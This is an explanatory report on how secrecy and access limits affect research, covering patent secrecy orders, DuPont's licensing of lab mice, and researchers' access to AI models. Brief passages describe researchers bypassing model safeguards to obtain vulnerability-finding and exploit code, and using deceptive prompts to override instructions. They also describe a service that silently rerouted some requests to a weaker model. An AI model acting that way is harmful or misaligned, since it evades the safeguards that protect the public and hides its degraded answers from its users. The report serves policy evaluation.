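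The main result also depends on separating contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the wartime research programme, from other owners. Gross found no detectable effect for the contractors. With both groups together, the difference between 1945 and 1940 is only 3 points, and its interval includes zero. He notes that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If that is the reason, letting vetted people share restricted knowledge may avoid much of the harm to later research. But contractors also had a government customer, which could have kept their work going anyway.

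The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. The gap then faded, so Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals. Patents did not list their citations until February 1947, so he could not observe follow-on patents granted before then.

### Effects on the inventors and on sales

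Companies that received many secrecy orders tended to shift away from patenting in the affected technologies after the war. Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. He estimates that a company whose applications in a technology were all under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in 1946–1950 than one with almost none, after allowing for their patenting in the early 1930s. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was largest among companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and those without government research contracts.

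These companies may have invented less, or they may have kept their inventions out of the patent system to avoid another order. Gross's data cannot settle which explanation is right, but he leans towards the first because the effect was stronger in small companies, and he would expect large ones to be the ones switching to trade secrets.

He could study commercial use only in chemicals, where manufacturers circulated product catalogues. He searched five Du Pont catalogues from 1938 to 1955–56 for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents not reviewed for secrecy appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The early gap may have arisen because Du Pont held back its own inventions or stopped selling those of other companies.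 Other manufacturers may also have sold substitutes, so the gap does not show that customers went without.

### Did the secrets stay hidden?

Gross also tested the effect of secrecy by tracking word use. He found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then counted how often each stem appeared each year from 1935 to 1955 in the text of non-secret patents and in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, the stems from secret patents were no more common than the others. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher. In the books, it rose by about 0.4 uses per million words more than that of other new stems (95% interval 0.04 to 0.8). Stems from patents that reviewers had considered but left open showed no such jump in the books.

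The timing suggests that the secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view, but other controls also loosened when the war ended. The government had classified much of its own military research, and after 1945 its engineers could write more freely about radar whether or not a patent application was under an order. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the orders from that of other wartime security measures.

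Gross also cannot show whether secrecy denied anything to the enemy. Word counts in American patents and a collection of books do not show what German or Japanese engineers knew. They may have stolen an invention, made it independently, or had no use for it. The programme's rules allowed reviewers to lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology, which was in effect a test of marginal risk. But a reviewer wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. In one agency's records, Gross found notes of early release for only 311 of 4,837 orders.

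Historians might get closer to measuring whether secrecy improved safety by searching captured research records for a sample of the secret inventions. Secrecy probably helped if enemy laboratories wanted an invention but lacked it, and made rapid progress on similar ones that the Americans had published. An evaluator of a withheld AI technique would need similar evidence about the people it was withheld from, such as whether they developed it themselves and how much later.

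### Secrecy orders since 1951

Congress replaced the wartime law with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Secrecy orders under the act last a year, and the agency concerned can renew them. New orders are much rarer than in wartime. Gross reports 1,171 new orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. Orders accumulate, though, and the Federation of American Scientists lists 6,471 in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

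*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that were held under a secrecy order and later published. It compared secrecy with ordinary disclosure, whereas Gross compared longer with shorter secrecy. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the study looked at citations to the older public patents that the secret patents had cited. Suppose an inventor improves a published antenna design and the government makes the improvement secret. Other inventors can still build on the old design, but they miss ideas the improvement might have given them. If such ideas matter, fewer new patents should cite the old design.

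For each secret patent, the researchers found ordinary patents in the same class and year whose examiners had also handled secret ones. They then matched the older patents that each group cited by class, filing year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations received before the secrecy order. For orders lasting at least three years, this left 505 older patents cited by secret patents and 1,244 cited by ordinary ones. Both sets had averaged 2.81 citations before the orders. During the secrecy period, the patents cited by secret ones averaged 2.33 more citations, compared with 3.72 for those cited by ordinary ones.

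After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated loss is 1.35 citations per patent. The reported fall of about 40% is relative to the average for both groups combined; relative to the ordinary group alone, it is 36%. An alternative model for count data gives 29%. The gap did not close after publication, and five years later the cumulative loss was about 2.5 citations.

Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year provide a placebo test. Until late 2000 the patent office published a patent only when it granted it, typically about two years after filing, so these orders delayed nothing. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that they had no significant effect during the secrecy period, but the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about 49% of the average, which is more than the main result. The test is more convincing up to five years after publication, where it rules out a fall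 of more than about 21%, compared with a main estimate of 45%.

Citations might have fallen because companies in sensitive fields stopped filing patents, even if they invented just as much. To check, the researchers looked separately at companies with no defence research contracts, and their citations fell too. The drop came mainly from inventors more than 500 km away, perhaps because nearby inventors could learn about the work through local contacts while distant ones had to rely on publications. The researchers could not separate the effect of losing the patent document from that of losing talks, papers and trade shows, which a secrecy order also forbids.

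They conclude that the Act achieves its aim of making sensitive technology less visible. But they counted only citations by American patents, so their evidence is about the Act's downside. It doesn't show whether inventors in rival countries learned of the secret technologies.

### Publishing sooner

Unlike the secrecy orders, a 1999 law sped up disclosure. It required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting for the grant. The legal right stayed the same, so the reform comes closer than the secrecy orders to isolating the effect of disclosure. The law did not affect European patents, so Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. They estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half.

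After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Some of the speed is expected, because people can cite a document earlier if it appears earlier. Highly similar patents also came to overlap less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. These results are harder to explain by timing, and they suggest that companies were wasting less effort on inventions that others had already made. In an earlier version of the paper, Hegde and colleagues also found that companies more exposed to slow patent grants raised their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure.

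These studies and the research on Celera's private database provide fairly consistent evidence that hiding technical information slows later work, but none of them measured a safety outcome.

For AI, the findings matter most for decisions to withhold research methods or technical details. They matter less for restricting a finished model, whose users may want its answers without caring how it works. But publishing methods or technical details early can help attackers, as when researchers reveal a software flaw before anyone has fixed it.

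### The Eco-Patent Commons

In January 2008 several large multinational companies set up the Eco-Patent Commons, a non-profit scheme that let anyone use certain patented environmental inventions without paying royalties. In *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, Hall and Helmers compared 238 of the patents, covering 90 inventions, with other patents in the same technologies or held by the same companies. They wanted to learn why companies had donated the patents and whether the scheme could spread green technology. In 2013 they suggested that it had the potential to do so.

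The scheme closed in 2016, when it covered 248 patents on 94 inventions. In *Green Technology Diffusion*, Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018) studied it again, using a survey of the participating companies and new data on the patents. They concluded that the scheme had not increased the diffusion of the donated inventions, and identified structural problems with it. The first study had judged the patents promising partly from what they covered, but that could not show whether anyone would use them.

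A free licence helps only people who want an invention, can use it, and have avoided it because of the patent. Suppose 100 factories could install a patented device for cleaning waste water. Sixty have no reason to, because nobody charges them for polluting the river. Thirty would like to, but lack engineers who know how to run the device. Only the remaining ten are ready to install it but unwilling to pay for a licence. Waiving the royalty can bring in ten factories at most, while a tax on pollution or a training programme might bring in many more.

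Patents often omit the practical knowledge needed to make an invention work, such as suppliers, settings and common mistakes. Sampat describes a survey from the 1980s that suggests this knowledge matters. Research executives in 130 lines of business generally rated production experience, along with sales and service, above patents as ways to protect new products. If a company's lead comes mainly from its experience, giving up the patent will not let rivals catch up.

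The disappointing result may have other causes. Companies are likely to donate patents they expect to earn little from, and they may never have intended to sue anyone over them. Either would make the Commons a poor test of what would happen if companies donated valuable patents they were enforcing. Diffusion is also hard to measure, because a factory can use a free invention without signing a contract or filing a patent that cites the original.

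### Pledging patents on AI safety techniques

A developer could make a similar pledge for its patents on techniques such as detecting dangerous requests or marking AI-generated images so that software can recognise them. The argument for it is that competitors would have one less reason to leave out a safeguard. No pledge devoted to AI safety techniques appears to exist yet.

The Eco-Patent Commons gives some reason to doubt that patent pledges would spread AI safeguards. Like pollution controls, safeguards mostly benefit people other than the company that pays for them, so demand may be weak even when the technique is free. A small developer may also lack the staff to test a filter, the examples of misuse needed to train it, or the computing power to run it on every request, and a pledge provides none of these. A developer that wanted competitors to adopt its filter would probably achieve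 more by publishing working code, test data and instructions, as long as these did not make the filter much easier to evade.

The evidence is mixed on whether patents are a barrier in software. In a survey of young American companies that Sampat describes, software companies ranked patents as the least effective way to gain a competitive advantage, which suggests that waiving them would change little. But the court rulings that Galasso and Schankerman studied suggest that patents are a barrier in computers and electronics. A patent pledge by a large developer might therefore do more than the environmental scheme did, if small companies were avoiding the developer's patented techniques.

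Before making a pledge, a developer could ask companies that do not use a technique why not. If few mention patents, there is little point in going further. If many do, the developer could list comparable patented techniques, free a random half immediately and the rest two years later, and count how many competitors' products use each one in the meantime. The developer would have to include techniques it valued and publish the same technical help for both halves, so that only the legal right differed. With a few dozen techniques, the comparison would detect only a large effect. Adoption would still be a proxy for safety, since a competitor might install a safeguard badly or set it so loosely that it stopped very little misuse.

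## Laboratory mice and outside researchers' access to AI models

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two patented methods for engineering laboratory mice, and it set strict terms for academics who wanted to use the animals. It relaxed those terms in 1998 and 1999 under agreements with the US National Institutes of Health. The mice themselves did not change, so economists could compare research on them before and after the agreements. Outside researchers who study AI models also depend on a company's terms, but no comparable study of AI models appears to exist.

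### DuPont's terms

Scientists study human diseases in mice by inserting, deleting or switching off particular genes. DuPont researchers developed the Cre-lox method, which turns a gene on or off in a chosen tissue. Harvard researchers developed the Oncomouse, which carries a gene that causes cancer. DuPont held an exclusive licence to the Oncomouse patent because it had helped fund the work.

An academic who made a mouse by either method could share it with a colleague only if both signed DuPont's licence. They had to pay a fee, sign a formal contract for the transfer, report their progress to DuPont every year and give the company rights to any commercial product of the research. Remaking the mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and still infringed the patent.

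The Oncomouse was easier to get than Cre-lox mice, which remained scarce. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds and distributes research mice, defied DuPont by announcing that the laboratory would supply Oncomice without a licence. Scientists could then get one if they accepted the legal risk.

The NIH agreements for Cre-lox (July 1998) and the Oncomouse (July 1999) let researchers at non-profit institutions share the mice under a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory distributed them, and DuPont gave up its claim on later discoveries.

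### What changed after the agreements

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, matched each mouse to the paper that first described it and counted that paper's citations through 2006. Their sample of 2,223 papers covered 52 Cre-lox mice and 160 Oncomice. The comparison group was 2,171 mice engineered in other ways and 255 with natural mutations, which scientists could share freely throughout.

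Murray and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design and measured changes as proportions. They controlled for each paper's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. They treated the first two years of each agreement separately because new experiments take time to be published.

Citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 24% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 17% up to 2003 and 34.5% from 2004 to 2006. It was larger for Cre-lox (32%) than for the Oncomouse (21%), as one would expect if obtaining the animals had been a bigger obstacle than the legal risk of using them.

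Murray and colleagues also split the citations by whether the citing author, institution, journal or subject keyword had appeared in earlier citations of the same mouse paper.

| Change in citations, both agreements together | New to that mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +28% | +11% |
| Institution | +22.5% | +16.3% |
| Journal | +26% | +13% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | −1.5% (not statistically significant) |

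Much of the growth came from newcomers, who used the mice to study new subjects. A citation database assigned the keywords, so authors could not make their work look more varied by choosing unusual ones.

The further breakdown by basic and applied journals is less convincing. Citations of Cre-lox papers rose by 108% in basic journals and barely changed in applied ones. But basic journals supplied only a little over half of the classified citations in the whole sample. At that share, a 108% rise would have increased total citations of Cre-lox papers by about 60%, rather than the estimated 32%. Cre-lox papers may have had a different mix of citations, but with only 52 mice, the breakdown deserves little weight.

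*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version, also reports more new researchers and more varied research. It adds that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which matters because the usual defence of patents is that people invent less without them. But the agreements covered only non-profit institutions, so DuPont could still charge companies.

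### How far to trust the 24%

Murray and colleagues argue that the agreements surprised almost all the scientists who used the mice, so few would have postponed experiments to wait for them. But if Cre-lox was becoming more popular than other methods anyway, its citations would have grown faster even without any agreement, and the gap would have widened over time, as it did. Murray and colleagues attribute the widening to early papers that opened up new lines of research.

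The result is also weak evidence about the total amount of research. Suppose 200 affected papers and 2,000 comparison papers each receive 18 citations a year. After the agreements, scientists switch mice without doing any more research, so each affected paper gains 4 citations a year and each comparison paper loses 0.4. The affected papers now receive 22 and the others 17.6, so the estimated gain is 25%, even though total citations have not changed. More variety could still be valuable in that case, but it would be wrong to claim that openness produced more science.

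Citations are also a proxy. Murray and colleagues think it implausible that scientists would time their citations to match the agreements. But some scientists had shared mice informally against their universities' advice, and had reason to keep quiet about it before 1998. Part of the rise in citations could come from scientists openly reporting work they were already doing.

### Which AI research needs the weights

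The two mice correspond roughly to two situations in AI. An outsider who cannot get the weights (the trained parameters) of a model because a company offers it only through its own service is like a scientist without a Cre-lox mouse. Someone who tests such a model through the service is more like an Oncomouse user, who has access but may be breaking the owner's terms.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research on alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (how models work internally) needs direct access to a model's parameters and internal activity. Ordinary interfaces do not provide this, though other research needs only an interface. Z.AI, a co-author, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the argument, but the need for direct access is a technical point that is easy to check.

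| Research question | Access needed | What can stop an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| What happens inside the model when it gives a false answer? | Weights | The developer keeps them private |
| Do the safeguards survive further training? | Weights, or a service that retrains the model | No such service, or a ban on removing safeguards |
| Does an earlier result hold up? | Weights, or the same version online | The developer retires or changes the model |
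| Does the model treat groups of people differently? | Interface | Terms of service, account bans, cost |
| Can a reworded request get past the safeguards? | Interface | Terms of service, account bans |

An evaluator should count interpretability research separately from tests of a particular company's safeguards. Interpretability researchers can often use an open-weight model instead, so keeping one model closed may only slightly reduce the number of papers they publish. Tests of a company's safeguards have to be run on that company's model, because results from another model don't show whether those safeguards work.

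### Terms of service and account bans

The main statement of the problem is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper argues that companies' terms, written to deter malicious users, also forbid safety research, and that companies enforce them by suspending accounts. Developers say they support independent research, but their documents do not make clear when a test breaks the rules. The paper proposes a safe harbour, a commitment by developers not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. In March 2024 an accompanying open letter asked companies to make that commitment.

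The paper's evidence is a summary of experiences that its authors and their colleagues shared in discussion. It can show that the problem exists, but not how many projects researchers abandoned or accounts companies closed. People who have lost an account are also more likely to talk about the problem than people who haven't. A survey like those that asked biomedical researchers about patents would better show how common the problem is.

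The paper treats a clause in the terms of the image generator Midjourney as a threat to research on copyright, but this example is weaker than it looks. The clause applies only to users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money, and it warns them that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". How much it deters research depends on how a cautious researcher or a university lawyer reads it.

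Developers could supply better numbers. They know how many accounts they suspend, how many of the owners appeal and say they were doing research, and how many they reinstate.

### The copyright exemption

Researchers also worry about copyright law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2024), the Register recommends an exemption only when "the preponderance of the evidence" supports it. Supporters of an exemption may struggle to meet even this standard, because research that was never done leaves no record.

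In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption covering research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The vulnerability-reporting company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers supported the request, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The Librarian refused it on the Register's recommendation. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Register thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns".

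If that is right, a study of the exemption would have found no effect even if restrictions were suppressing a lot of research. Removing one barrier has no effect when another is enough to prevent the work, as may have happened with the donated environmental patents.

According to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*, the decision did settle that researchers do not break this law by using deceptive prompts to override a model's instructions, registering again after a ban or getting round limits on the number of requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called this "a partial win", because other techniques may still break the copyright act or the main US anti-hacking statute. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking statute, but a company can still close a researcher's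 account.

The refusal still stands, and the next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and sets the timetable. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### A hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

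Unlike bans and legal threats, limits built into an AI service can be hidden from researchers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a limit on help with building the most capable AI models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, researchers noticed that the service refused some requests and quietly passed others to a weaker model, and that the documentation did not mention this. The affected requests included training rival language models and debugging AI code. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes the hidden limit as a plan that Anthropic dropped, whereas Engadget describes it as already operating. Both articles rely on reporting by WIRED.

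After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but promised to tell users when it refuses a request or sends it to a weaker model.

A hidden limit makes a researcher's measurements wrong, and the researcher can't tell. Suppose someone tests a model that can solve 80% of a set of 200 programming tasks, but the service silently reroutes 80 of the tasks to a weaker model that can solve only 50%. The researcher records 136 successes, or 68%, and publishes that as the stronger model's ability. If Anthropic later reroutes only 20 tasks, the score rises to 77%, and the model seems to have improved when only the filter has changed.

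A weaker model can also harm safety research that only uses it as a tool. A researcher might ask it to debug the training code for a new safeguard, receive poor code and conclude that the safeguard does not work.

If the limit is visible, the researcher can exclude the 80 rerouted tasks and report a score of 80% on the other 120. This result is still incomplete, because the filter may have removed the hardest tasks, but readers know what is missing.

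Secrecy also hides the restriction from anyone trying to evaluate it. Researchers who don't know about a limit carry on as before, so the number of papers stays level while their quality falls. If they leave once they find out, the number of papers drops when they learn of the restriction rather than when it began, and a before-and-after comparison will use the wrong date.

One argument for concealing the limit is that rivals could learn from a notice which requests trigger it, and then reword them. A developer with this concern could log the rerouted requests and give the log to researchers some months later, or tell vetted researchers in confidence.

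Fable 5's data retention may also keep away researchers who handle patient records or unpublished software flaws. The Decoder reports that Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety filters, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason.

### Are security researchers moving to open-weight models?

If restrictions drive researchers to models that anyone can download, the developer can no longer see their work, and the restriction protects less than it seems to. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, quotes people in the security industry. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains that the limits on American models change almost daily, even for vetted users, and says this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models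 such as Z.AI's GLM. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group says filters block defenders because they often check that a bug is real by asking a model to exploit it.

These are anecdotes, and the article gives no counts. One of them suggests that restrictions are only part of the cause. Paolo Stagno of the company CrowdFense finds vetting schemes patronising, but he prefers local models for finding software flaws because he fears that a sensitive flaw could leak from an online service. He would presumably still prefer local models if the online ones had no restrictions.

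Researchers could record which model each published vulnerability report or security paper used, and check whether the monthly share using open-weight models jumps after a developer tightens its filters. This would be more useful than counting total downloads of open-weight models, since most of their users are not security researchers.

### The missing study

Fable 5 is a poor subject for a repeat of the mouse study. The limit was in place from the model's release, so there are no earlier papers to compare with, and the model's temporary withdrawal that summer would make later papers harder to interpret. The closest match to the NIH agreements would be a developer publishing the weights of a model it had previously offered only through its own service. The comparison group would be models of similar age and ability that stayed closed.

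An evaluation would count safety studies that name one of these models in their methods. Studies of interpretability and of whether safeguards survive retraining should increase once the weights are public. Studies of bias or persuasion done through an interface should change much less, so they offer a rough placebo test. The test is rough because researchers with their own copy of a model no longer risk an account ban, which may encourage these studies too.

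Monthly counts could run from a year before the release to two years after it, leaving out the first six months after release, when researchers are still doing experiments and writing them up. The evaluator would need to adjust for the age of each model, because interest in a model fades quickly when a better one appears. As in the mouse study, it would help to record whether the authors, institutions and topics were new to that model. The evaluator should also count safety papers on all models together, to detect whether researchers had merely switched models.

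To measure the effect of a safe harbour, an evaluator should count the papers that test a developer's models through the interface before and after the developer adopts one, and compare the change with the change for developers that have made no such promise. Comparing only the number of papers could mislead, because companies that adopt a safe harbour may already be friendlier to researchers. A count of flaws that outsiders reported, and that the developer confirmed and fixed, would come closer to a safety outcome than a count of papers.

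Statistical power would be a serious problem. Murray and colleagues had 212 affected mice, whereas only a few developers are likely to open a closed model in any year. With a single release, the effect of a price cut in the same month could be mistaken for the effect of publishing the weights, so the evaluator would need perhaps a dozen releases on different dates. If developers publish only models they have already replaced, the study would measure interest in outdated models and would probably understate what researchers lose while the current ones stay closed.

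## Two sudden withdrawals of an AI model

At least twice, a government order has led a company to withdraw a popular AI model almost at once. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, and Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Users did not choose the timing, so researchers could compare users' work before, during and after each withdrawal. They measured programmers' output, analysts' forecasts and share prices, but none measured misuse, privacy breaches or any other safety outcome.

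### The first estimate of the Italian ban

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, under threat of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI then blocked Italian internet addresses. It reopened the service after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

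While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first estimate of its effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used a difference-in-differences analysis of records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They concluded that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

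The 50% fall was in only one kind of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity, for users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile and for users who did not. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a significant fall. On a typical day, 2.4% of users with an organisation published a release, a packaged version of their software for others to install. The ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 90%. These users' total activity did not change significantly.

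Italians also looked for ways to get around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost two days of work while finding a way to use ChatGPT again.

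### The version that replaced it

In June 2024 the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days on each side of the ban instead of two. They also split users by experience, counting anyone who had opened a GitHub account before 2017 as experienced. The table shows some of their estimates. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the ban had no effect, adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

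| Users and outcome | Daily average | Effect of the ban (percentage points) | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: any output | 23.1% | +0.6 | 0.96 |
| Less experienced: any output | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.18 |
| Less experienced: share of suggested changes accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 | below 0.01 |
| Experienced: closed a reported problem | 2.0% | −0.8 | 0.11 |

(The acceptance figure is low because days without a suggestion count as zero.)

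The 50% fall no longer appeared. Overall output did not change, and less experienced users did slightly more and better work for a few days. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems, a task Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as routine. They attribute the novices' improvement to the loss of a tool that often produced faulty code, which novices struggled to detect and correct. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have distracted people.

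The new results also call for caution. After the adjustment, only two of the 40 main estimates are statistically significant at the customary 5% level, and both concern changes by less experienced users that project owners accepted. The loss for experienced users is not significant at that level. As a placebo test, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. Less experienced Italians' output appeared to rise by 1.6 points, nearly as much as the 1.9 points in 2023. The placebo result was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that the 2023 rise was seasonal. Less experienced Italians were also active for about 16% longer each day during the ban, so some of the extra output may come from the extra time.

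### What the change of result teaches

The first study was almost bound to exaggerate any effect it found. Releases are rare and the sample was small, so an estimated fall had to be about 40% or more to be statistically significant. If the true fall had been 15%, the study would have either found no significant effect or reported a fall more than twice the true size.

Testing several outcomes raised the risk of a false positive. With eight independent comparisons and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in three. The chance was probably lower here because the measures overlapped. Even so, the first paper's abstract presented the only statistically significant fall as a fall in "output".

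The two papers do not show which change removed the 50% estimate. The new version used a different sample, period and grouping of users, and releases are no longer among its main outcomes. The 2023 estimate may have been right for releases by people with employers. But an official who read only the abstract in April 2023 would have thought that blocking ChatGPT halved programmers' output, a much broader claim than the data supported.

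An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the main outcome they will measure and the length of the study before looking at the data. This is possible even for a sudden ban, because an agency that expects to issue such orders can write the plan in advance. Early estimates still show which data exist, but their size is not very reliable until someone repeats them on a larger sample.

### Share prices during the same ban

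Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the ban's effect on share prices in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023). They ranked firms by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian firms performed about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms lost the most.

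Lost productivity cannot account for a fall of that size. If a firm is worth 15 years of its profits, losing a month's profit reduces its value by about 0.6%. Investors must have been reacting to something more lasting, such as the prospect of stricter AI regulation in Italy. The exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation. Bertomeu and colleagues also found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole, so the 9% is a gap between firms rather than a loss to the economy.

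The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), instead emphasizes the finding that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. Because both groups covered the same firms, changes in those firms' prospects cannot easily explain the difference. However, the study still measures analysts' output. A test of the regulator's aim would have compared the number of people whose personal data ChatGPT exposed, or the number of children who used it, before and after the new controls.

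### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government sent the company an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

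The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile users could bypass the model's safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order, stated its legal basis, or disclosed a specific national-security finding.

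Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

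### How Hua measured the effect

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to test whether Fable 5 had helped programmers. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it into the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua searched GitHub for pull requests with such a line.

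The affected group was 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named the older Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua divided the period into four phases, leaving out a few days around the suspension and the return.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Affected group's pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
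| P0: before release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet available |
| P1: available | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| P2: suspended | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| P3: restored | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

The outcome was whether someone merged a pull request within seven days. Hua estimated this equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is 1 if someone merged within seven days a pull request that developer i opened on day t, and 0 otherwise.
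- αᵢ is a constant for each developer, which accounts for lasting differences such as skill.
- γₜ is a constant for each day, which accounts for anything that affected all developers that day.
- P0, P1 and P3 are 1 for the affected group's pull requests in that phase and 0 otherwise. The suspension, P2, has no term because it is the baseline.
- β₁ and β₃ are the difference-in-differences estimates. They show how much the affected group's merge rate differed from its rate during the suspension, beyond any change in the comparison group.
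- β₀ is a placebo estimate, because Fable 5 was unavailable both before its release and during the suspension.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Hua's main estimate, the average of β₁ and β₃, is that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data therefore fit a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. Developers did not use Fable 5 for everything even when they could, so Hua also divided the estimate by the change in use, about 54 percentage points. This gives a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

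The developers did not slow down either. Counting all their pull requests, with or without a model's name, they opened 4.8 a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, when 1,208 developers switched by choice. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua attributes this to programmers mostly giving AI tools tasks the older model could already do.

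### Weak points in the Fable 5 result

Before Fable 5 came out, the affected developers merged 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days, which left little room for improvement. If the rate without Fable 5 is 92% and the model prevents a quarter of the failures to merge, the merge rate rises by only 2 points, well inside Hua's interval. The top of the interval, 4.3 points, would mean that Fable 5 prevented more than half of the failures. The study therefore rules out a large change in the merge rate, but not a large proportional fall in failures.

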